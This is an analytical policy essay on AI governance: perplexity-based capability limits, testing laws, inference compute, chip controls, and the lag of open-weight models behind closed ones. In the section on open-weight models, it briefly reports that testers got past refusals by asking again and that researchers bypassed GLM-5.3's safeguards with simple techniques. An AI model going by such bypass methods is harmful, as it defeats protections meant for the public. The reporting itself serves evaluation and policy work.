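OpenAI has proposed limiting a general measure of capability instead of testing for each danger separately. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to agree on limits that change over time, and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Eight days earlier, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity as the measure.

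Perplexity shows how well a pre-trained model predicts text. The model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and its loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens. Then

perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI's loss on its internal code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which its models began to solve open mathematical problems. This means the typical probability the model gave the right token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

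One clear advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute limit is that a better pre-training method shows up directly as a lower loss. Tenobrus, a commentator from METR, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Perplexity is also much cheaper to measure than performance on a cyber range.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a loss near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Reinforcement learning after pre-training produced most of that difference. Kaplan warned that a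 limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so the numbers aren't comparable. A developer that switched to harder-to-predict code would report a higher loss and appear further from the limit. Neither OpenAI essay names an outside body to check the figures, while Kaplan raises the idea of placing evaluators inside the companies.

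Even an honestly reported figure may give little warning, because abilities can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as the overall trend for the best open-weight models (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If that held under a limit, a year's progress would take nearly two years. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models. Developers facing a limit would also put more effort into post-training, so the real slowdown would probably be smaller.

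### How efficiency weakens a required test

If efficiency improves tenfold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train in December 2026 will take only 10²⁴ two years later. Dozens of models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, so regulators might have to test hundreds. Compute thresholds for testing would miss most of them.

Running the tests would be cheap. AISI completed twelve runs on Zero Energy within four days, for about $2,000 in model usage. Finding the models to test would be much harder. A cluster of 750 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 40 days and is too small to stand out, so a developer could avoid a test by not announcing its training run.

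Developers can also change a model after it passes. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts in AISI's first test and six of ten in the second, which used a newer version. The increase could be partly luck, but the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had done. A certificate for the first version would have been weak evidence of what the second could do. Regulators could require a new test after each major update to a closed model, but they can't retest every modified copy of an open-weight one.

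### How long a testing law could help

Withholding tests gives no real control over either aim today. Requiring developers to pass a test could help deny a fixed capability until about 2029, though the date could plausibly fall anywhere from 2027 to 2032. By the end of 2028, the hardest checkable tasks may take a person a year, and a model with today's most dangerous abilities may need only a hundredth of the compute it needs now. The later end of the range assumes that evaluators find good tests that don't depend on how long tasks take people, and that China also requires its developers to pass them.

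The delay for any one capability would be much shorter. A law that covers only American and European developers can keep a capability from the public for about four to seven months, if open-weight models elsewhere stay that far behind.

Requiring a test before a model's release does little to change the leader's lead. Developers can keep training while they wait for approval, and rivals who rely on distilling the leader's model also have to wait for its release. The leader would mainly lose sales.

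AISI's next range will provide some of the best evidence. If no model solves it within a year of its first use, tests can keep up with models for longer than this estimate assumes. Evaluators could also retest a closed model six months after approval, using the best new software for running agents. If its measured abilities had grown sharply with no change to the weights, a certificate would be of little use even for an unmodified model. A first decision by the European Commission to keep a model off the market would show whether developers obey such decisions. If Congress passes either bill, the standard for blocking a model will matter more than the choice of tests.

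## Whether running AI at scale will keep needing large data centres

One copy of a model runs on a few chips, but a million agents probably need tens of thousands of chips today and will probably still need thousands in 2028. A small actor can therefore get hold of a capable model years before it can run that model on a large scale. Controlling inference limits how much work someone can do with AI, but it doesn't stop an attacker who needs only a few copies. Separate agents rarely need to exchange data quickly, so the chips don't have to be in one building, and large-scale inference is easier to spread across sites than a large training run.

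### How many chips a million agents need

To produce one token, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter (each parameter it uses for that token). A model with 10¹¹ active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A chip that delivers 3 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, about 30 percent of an H100's full speed, produces

3 × 10¹⁴ / (2 × 10¹¹) = 1,500 tokens a second

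A million agents that each write 50 tokens a second would produce 50 million tokens a second, which takes about 33,000 chips. At the power use of Amazon's 2023 cluster, these would draw about 42 megawatts. A fivefold gain in efficiency would cut this to about 6,700 chips and 8 megawatts. A thousand agents would need about 33 chips without that gain.

This simple sum leaves out the text agents take in and the memory they use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models both for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. When each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips generates about 400,000 tokens a second, compared with 3.4 million under the simple sum. Input explains almost all of the difference, since the rack also processes eight tokens of input for each one it generates.

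Agents that work on large programs or long documents have much more input. Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could produce at the end of 2025. The last column scales this to a million agents writing 50 tokens a second:

| Input for every 1,000 tokens of output | Output of all 3.4 million chips, per second | Chips for a million agents |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens | 8,500 |
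| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens | 28,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens | 340,000 |

The bottom row is too high for most real agents because it assumes that the chips process the whole input afresh for each request. Downing's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (2026) reports that agents mostly go over text they have already processed. Operators keep the intermediate results in the KV cache so that the chips don't have to compute them again. In Quilici, Shan and Ibarra's *AgentX* (2026), a test based on long coding sessions, the cache covers more than 95 percent of the input.

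Caching saves arithmetic but takes up memory. By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6 needs about 35 kilobytes of cache per token, or 4.5 gigabytes for an agent with 128,000 tokens of context. Once a GB200 rack has loaded the model, it has room for the caches of about 2,900 such agents. A million agents would need 350 racks, or 25,000 chips, just to hold their caches, and a fivefold cut in arithmetic wouldn't reduce that number. Model designs with smaller caches could reduce it, and operators can move the caches of idle agents to cheaper memory.

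Memory also affects speed. For each token, the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory (500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6), but one fetch can serve hundreds of users. In Epoch AI's idealised formula, a rack produces about 110,000 tokens a second when serving 100 users and 670,000 when serving 870. Large services therefore produce more tokens per chip than small ones. An operator can give faster answers by serving fewer users at a time, but each token then costs more. Erdil (2025) works out this trade-off in detail in *Inference Economics of Language Models*.

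FLOP alone is a poor measure of how much inference a country can run. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and connections as well as FLOP. On this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### Falling prices and growing demand

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly inference gets cheaper. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the price per token, to account for reasoning models writing more. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year.

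Cheaper chips and competition between sellers explain part of this. To isolate the effect of algorithms, the team looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host and which therefore sell for close to what they cost to run. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they found that prices fell about threefold a year. For the science test GPQA, the 90 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 6.8. Prices fell much faster for high scores (31-fold a year) than for low ones (1.7-fold), so the newest abilities may get cheaper fastest.

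Stewart (2026) reports a higher estimate in *The Epoch Brief*: David Roodman and Luke Emberson found that the cost of a fixed level of performance had fallen 47 percent a quarter over three years, or about 13-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which leaves about 8.5-fold a year for better algorithms and lower profit margins together. Prices alone don't show how much each contributed, so 8.5 is best treated as an upper figure for algorithms and 3 as a cautious one.

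Users have responded by buying more and better AI. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. By Downing's figures, agents now account for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and people for 1.4 trillion. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and has reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them only 3.4-fold, though it had to use rough proxies for demand.

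A fixed job therefore needs fewer chips every year, but competing companies and states keep using all the chips they can get. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated that the world could run 30 to 170 million agents using the best models, or almost 2 billion using cheap ones, on the chips that projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027 would allow. Because agents don't sleep, those using the best models could work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees.

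About 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI. If these agents were divided in the same proportions, China could run 3 to 17 million of them, which would work as many hours as 14 to 72 million employees. China would have far fewer agents than the United States, but still a very large workforce.

### AI on consumer hardware

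In 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent on GPQA in December 2024. Seven months later, LG's EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 percent.

The real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. The data also end in August 2025, before long agent tasks became the main use of AI. A 32-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a gaming graphics card, but Kimi K2.6 is too large at 500 gigabytes. Free software such as llama.cpp can run larger models from a computer's ordinary memory. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) explains that this works because moving the weights often limits speed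 more than arithmetic does.

In *Small models, big threats*, a RAND study, Puri (2026) examined how much harm models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do. Results from over 5,000 open models showed that the model size needed to reach one benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated the computing power needed to repeat past cases of disinformation, phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes with AI. Most could be run on one older data-centre chip or a powerful Apple desktop, and ten of the older chips would be enough for even the highest estimates.

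These results show that such campaigns don't need much computing, but not that small models would succeed at them. Puri acknowledges this gap and cites indirect evidence, including an experiment in which a model with 7 billion parameters was politically persuasive. The evidence for software attacks is more direct. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in a controlled test, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

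Puri also explains that governments can't cover these cases by lowering their compute limits, because a limit low enough to stop the harmful campaigns would also stop much of science and business. Every ordinary workload he studied, including predicting protein structures and training a recommender system, needed more computing than any of the campaigns. He accepts that compute limits help against mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones, where more computing directly increases the harm.

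### Customer checks and reporting

Governments could ask cloud companies to find out who their customers are, who owns them and roughly what they use the chips for, along the lines Egan and Heim proposed. Relatively few companies would have to do most of the work. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

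In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that train certain large models. The reporting requirement would not have covered a customer running millions of copies of a finished model. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend chip export controls to cloud access.

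A cloud company can easily see how many chips a customer rents, but not who ultimately uses them. If an AI company serves 10 million people from rented chips, the cloud company sees one customer. For checks to be effective, the AI company would also have to watch for unusually heavy users. A customer can also split its work among several cloud companies, which would have to share records to notice.

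Reporting rules for large users go out of date as inference becomes more efficient. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres applies from about 750 H100s. By the simple calculation, that many chips can run 22,500 agents. If efficiency rises threefold a year, they could run about 200,000 agents of the same quality after two years and 600,000 after three. As with training thresholds, lowering the threshold each year would extend the rules to more ordinary companies.

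### Limits built into chips

Chip designers could also build controls into the hardware, and these would cover chips outside the cloud.

| Limit | How it works | Effect on large-scale inference |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip answers a coded message, and the delay shows how far away it can be | Helps find smuggled chips, but not what they run |
| Expiring licence | The chip slows down or stops unless its owner gets a new code | Could shut down a large service |
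| Connection limit | The chip exchanges data quickly with only a small group of other chips | Small, because one server or rack can hold a copy of the model |

A location check relies on the speed of light. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from a server to a chip and back, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. This may be enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia isn't in Beijing. Companies could use such checks for the tracking that the Chip Security Act would require.

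Connection limits would hold back training much more than inference, which makes them attractive to a government that wants to sell chips for everyday use without helping a rival build frontier models. They would be a poor way to limit the number of agents. Expiring licences would work better, but they need secure hardware, which millions of chips already in use lack. A state that owns the chips could also try to disable the mechanism.

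### Privacy and sovereignty

An inspector would often have to look at the data a service processes to tell whether the service is harmful, and that data may include medical records, legal advice or trade secrets. Counting chips and hours is less intrusive but gives little information about what the chips are used for. Some newer chips can encrypt a customer's data so that even the cloud company can't see it, which protects the customer but also prevents most monitoring. Checking who customers are and how much computing they use therefore seems easier to justify than inspecting what they process.

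Other countries object that such controls would let Washington switch off systems they depend on, such as those in hospitals or tax offices. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features, and argued that a built-in kill switch would also give hackers a target. Tao reports that China's Ministry of Commerce opposed the November 2026 rule, saying it interfered in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies.

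These objections also affect how long the controls last, because they push governments towards Chinese chips. Location checks would probably provoke less objection than expiring licences, because the checks don't let anyone turn the chip off.

### Inference on Chinese chips

Chinese chips already run much of the inference that Chinese companies need. Tao quotes Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute as saying that Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's processors can handle many inference tasks. Tao writes for a state newspaper, but readers can easily check that the open-source project vLLM Ascend lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several kinds of Ascend hardware.

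DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report. It intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them. If each chip has half the computing power of an H100, as Somala and Bye estimate for the Ascend 950, the simple sum gives 2.4 million agents. The plan depends on Huawei's output, since 160,000 chips are more than a tenth of what Huawei was expected to make in 2026. Huawei's own site at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, already has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and should reach 141,000 in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

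Inference suits weaker chips because a company can add more of them without connecting them all into one fast network. But agents need a lot of memory, and China is short of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Because memory often limits agents more than computing power does, China may catch up faster in running AI than in training it.

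### Estimates for the two aims

| Use of AI | Scale needed | How long control of inference helps |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, disinformation, deepfakes | One to ten older chips | No control now |
| A single cyberattack, or advice on making a pathogen | A few chips | No control now |
| A million agents as capable as today's | About 33,000 H100s | Until about 2030 |
| A national lead in automated research and other work | As many chips as possible | Until about 2031 |

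The 2030 date is when a million agents of today's quality would fit on 750 H100s, if efficiency rises threefold a year:

ln(33,000 / 750) / ln 3 ≈ 3.4 years

At 8.5-fold a year, the date would be autumn 2028. If long inputs raise the number of chips per agent tenfold, the date at the threefold rate would be mid-2032. Most small groups still couldn't afford the chips, since 750 H100s cost over $20 million at 2025 prices.

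The 2031 estimate has a plausible range of 2029 to 2035. It is a year earlier than the estimate for chip restrictions in general because Chinese chips are better suited to inference than to training. If the memory gap kept narrowing at the rate Epoch AI projects up to 2028, it would fall below 2.5-fold before 2030. Slow growth in Chinese chip production would keep the overall compute gap above that level well into the 2030s. Efficiency gains that both countries share don't change the 2031 estimate.

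Researchers could narrow the 2030 estimate by giving agents the same long tasks every year and recording how many chips and how much memory they need to reach the same success rate. This would be more informative than token prices, which also reflect profit margins. The same test on the best model that fits on one gaming card would show whether the lag of 6 to 12 months also holds for agents. The main things to watch for the lead are Chinese output of high-bandwidth memory in 2027 and whether DeepSeek's data centre opens at its planned size. If both go well for China, 2029 becomes more likely than 2031.

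## How quickly open-weight models spread controlled capabilities

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, controls on chips, data and know-how can no longer keep that model's abilities from anyone able to run it. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on a general index and six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. People who would need years to be able to train a model as capable as the best closed ones can therefore download a comparable one within months.

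### What publication ends and what remains

Controls on chips and data make a capability expensive to create, but anyone who downloads the weights avoids that expense. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. A cluster of 750 H100s would need about seven and a half months to repeat that run, while copying the weights takes a few hours.

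Publishing a model's weights also permanently removes the developer's ability to watch for misuse, close accounts, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will still refuse some of them, but users can retrain it, and simpler methods are often enough. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests.

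Users still need hardware and skill to run open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at four bits each would take up 1,400 gigabytes, or the memory of 18 H100s. Those chips cost about $560,000 to buy at 2025 prices but can be rented by the hour. Smaller models need less hardware but are less capable. Figures in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best model that runs on one server ten points below the leader on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best that runs on a single chip 23 points below. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, also surveyed developers and found that open models reach everyday use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, mainly because the tools for running them are worse. These obstacles matter less to a state or a rich criminal group, and anyone who solves a setup problem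 can publish the solution.

### Months, points and percentages

Researchers measure the lag between open-weight and closed models by finding how long ago a closed model first performed as well as the best open-weight model. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. From January to May 2026 the lag averaged four months, compared with three in Epoch AI's estimate of October 2025. For the four-month figure, an open model has caught up if its score is not significantly lower than the closed model's. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months.

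Over the same period the gap averaged 8 ECI points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. The closed frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points represent

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

of progress at the average pace. This is longer than four months partly because of the lenient rule for counting a model as level, and partly because the frontier moves in jumps. Mozilla put the gap at 5 points on 1 September, after Kimi K3 came out.

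A percentage gap compares scores on the same day. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which was 8 percent below the 368 scored by Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached the open model's score 93 days earlier.

### American and Chinese models

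People often confuse the gap between open and closed models with the gap between American and Chinese models, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. But some Chinese models are closed, including several of Alibaba's, and some American ones are open. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, about three months further back than Moonshot's Kimi. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, the gap between open and closed models would widen at once without any change in the gap between the two countries.

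Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Bloomberg Intelligence measures this gap in percent. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that it fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that it fell to 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

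| Comparison | Source | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed | Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 to 6 months, 8 points |
| Open and closed | AISI, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed | Raschka, general index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days, 8 percent |
| American and Chinese | Epoch AI, general index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months |
| American and Chinese | Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6 percent |
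| American and Chinese | Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | 3 percent |

### Why the estimates differ

Percentages shrink when a test is easy. CAISI models the chance that an AI system solves a task as

1 / (1 + e^(−(capability − difficulty)))

Percentage gaps between models depend heavily on the tests, partly because the same difference in capability can produce a smaller gap on easier tasks. Suppose one model is one unit more capable than another. On a task whose difficulty matches the weaker model's capability, the weaker model succeeds 50 percent of the time and the stronger one 73 percent. On a task two units easier, they succeed 88 and 95 percent of the time, so the gap falls from 23 percentage points to 7. In March 2026, Stanford's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, while Bloomberg Intelligence still reported a much larger gap.

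Estimates of the lag in months also depend on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro about two months behind the American frontier in April, but CAISI put it eight months behind. Some of CAISI's tests were unpublished, so developers couldn't have trained for them. On one of these, which involved rewriting software in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 78 percent. On GPQA, which is public, they scored 90 and 96 percent. *How far behind are open models* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

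Estimates of the gap can also measure backwards or forwards in time. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated backward-looking gaps, finding that Kimi K3 matched the American frontier of 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier on the ECI, but of only about 1.5 months earlier on an index weighted towards coding and agent tasks. The forward-looking gap is the time until Chinese models match today's leader, which would be 11 months for Claude Mythos Preview on scaling01's trend line. Defenders need the forward-looking gap to know how long they have to prepare, but it is harder to estimate because it is a forecast.

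Most measures also leave out closed models that developers haven't released. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. The true lag between open-weight models and the most capable models in existence is therefore longer than the published one.

### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Raschka's figures show how far behind the closed frontier several major models were when their developers published the weights:

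| Model | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag has risen and fallen without a clear long-term trend. It also grows between releases, because closed developers keep improving their models while the published weights stay the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out and 93 days behind a month later.

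Open-weight models have become much more useful since early 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earned Anthropic its money. A lag of three or four months behind closed models matters more in 2026 than it did in early 2025 because it now applies to abilities that can do real damage.

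Kimi K3 drew the most attention. When Moonshot announced it on 16 July, it beat the leading American models at building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It did much worse at hacking. The joint British and American assessment published by NIST found that it reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

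Z.AI's GLM-5.3 narrowed this gap within weeks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that it performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. The lag on cyber tasks may therefore have shortened slightly since 2025, although AISI and Barry's organisation use different tests.

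Extrapolating from a single index can misleadingly suggest that the gap is about to close. In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, drew a trend line through one index and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin doubted the result because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found a gap of 93 days.

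### Why developers publish, and why they might stop

A developer with few chips can't serve the whole world, but it can publish its weights and let other companies run them. This brings users, reputation and free improvements from outside researchers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, became the most-used model on the marketplace OpenRouter. Success also attracts imitators. Epoch AI reports that Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1, and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

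Developers withhold weights mainly for financial reasons, because any cloud company can sell a published model without sharing the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a frontier run at the end of 2028 will cost about 12 times as much as one today, and few investors will want to fund a model that competitors can sell.

Some companies have changed their minds about releasing open weights more than once. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark only as a hosted service. Shortly before that release, Meta was reportedly planning to "eventually" offer open versions of its next models. Alibaba has also moved towards closed releases.

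If the Chinese developers had published nothing, the best open-weight model on 3 December would probably have been Ergo, and the lag would have been about six months instead of three. If every company near the frontier stopped, a smaller publisher would have to wait until it could afford to train an equivalent model. With a twentieth of the necessary compute and a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, that would take

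ln 20 / ln 10 ≈ 1.3 years

At a threefold gain it would take 2.7 years. Published weights from earlier models would remain available, and a small group could improve them, so the actual wait might be shorter. But the choices of perhaps half a dozen companies could still change the lag by a year or more.

### Policy in Washington and Beijing

In July 2026, Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* listed whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States among the main unanswered questions in American AI policy. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it doesn't cover open ones.

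An American ban on Chinese models could keep them out of American companies and might give their developers less reason to publish them. It would do little to keep the weights from criminals or foreign governments, who could download them elsewhere. It would also deprive American defenders of the models, including the Hugging Face staff who used GLM-5.2 during the July break-in.

The Chinese government has more direct influence over the lag because the leading publishers are under its jurisdiction. President Xi Jinping called for "openness" in AI development in July, and free models help Chinese companies win users abroad. But attackers can also use those models against Chinese hospitals and power companies. If Beijing decided that this risk outweighed the benefits, it could lengthen the lag faster than any American law could.

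### Benefits of open release and ways to manage it

AISI warns about the risks of open-weight models but also lists their benefits. Users can run a model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and rely on a version that nobody can change or withdraw. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, needs access to the weights. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori-language speech models, and East African farmers who use their phones to diagnose cassava disease without a signal.

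Competition also lowers prices. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro. The benefits for research are limited, though, because none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the full recipe for the training data.

Most of these benefits would survive a delay of a few months, so some researchers propose testing a model before its developer publishes the weights. Kimi K3 shows how this could work. Moonshot offered it as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes released their first results on 23 July, four days before that deadline, which is too little time to act on worrying results. A gap of six months would let defenders find and patch flaws while the developer could still withdraw the model. Developers could immediately publish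 models that lack dangerous abilities.

A delay works only if nearly all the leading publishers accept it. If Moonshot waited six months and Z.AI didn't, attackers would use Z.AI's slightly weaker model. Developers could also filter the training data, which would at least hold back unskilled users for a while.

### How the lag limits other controls

When the aim is to deny a fixed capability, a control on training lasts only until the affected actor can train the model or someone else publishes one, whichever comes first. If L is the lag in years,

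delay = the smaller of ln G / ln a and L

If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, an actor with a hundredth of the necessary compute would need 2.0 years to close the gap through efficiency gains alone. If open-weight models are three to seven months behind the frontier, the actor waits only that long. The wait would be the same even if the chip control would otherwise have lasted ten years.

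By the same formula, if algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, an actor with 56 percent of the necessary compute could train the model within three months, and one with 26 percent could do so within seven. Anyone with less will get the capability from published weights first. Chip controls can therefore directly delay only actors already close to the frontier, and almost no one a government would want to deny a weapon is that close.

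Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example. Anthropic limited access to it in April 2026 because it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. By the hundredfold calculation, a small group could train an equivalent in April 2028. But in September 2026, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, could also build such attacks. GLM-5.3 may be weaker than Mythos, and Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but the separate Firefox test supports the finding. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds that GLM-5.3 built those attacks from fixes that users had not yet received.

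Chip controls can still delay small actors indirectly by slowing the companies that publish open-weight models. If the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres widens the gap between American and Chinese models, as most analysts expect, open-weight models will probably fall further behind too. Controls on what an attacker needs after downloading a model, such as the chips to run a million copies or the DNA to make a pathogen, also remain useful.

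### Estimates for the two aims

Until around 2029, keeping the weights of the most capable models closed will probably delay the spread of each new dangerous capability by about six months, though the delay for any one capability could plausibly be three to 11 months. An ability that first appears in a closed model in December 2026 would be available to download around June 2027, and by about November at the latest. The 2029 date is a guess, with a range of 2027 to 2032, at when rising costs will stop companies near the frontier from publishing their best models. After that, the delay could grow to more than a year.

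Closed weights should help the United States hold its lead for as long as it has one, which is until about 2032 according to the estimate for chip restrictions. If an American company published its best model, Chinese developers could run it the same day, though the United States would still have more chips for running copies.

An ECI score for Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a useful early check on the gap. Stewart reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, so Kimi would need about 166 to keep the gap at the 8 points of early 2026. AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, is a better test of dangerous ability. If an open-weight model breaks into it before June 2027, six months is too long an estimate of the lag for cyberattacks, and if none does by the end of 2027, it is too short. Whether Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek release the weights of their next flagship models will matter even more. If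 two of the three keep their weights private, the change to a longer lag could come well before 2029.
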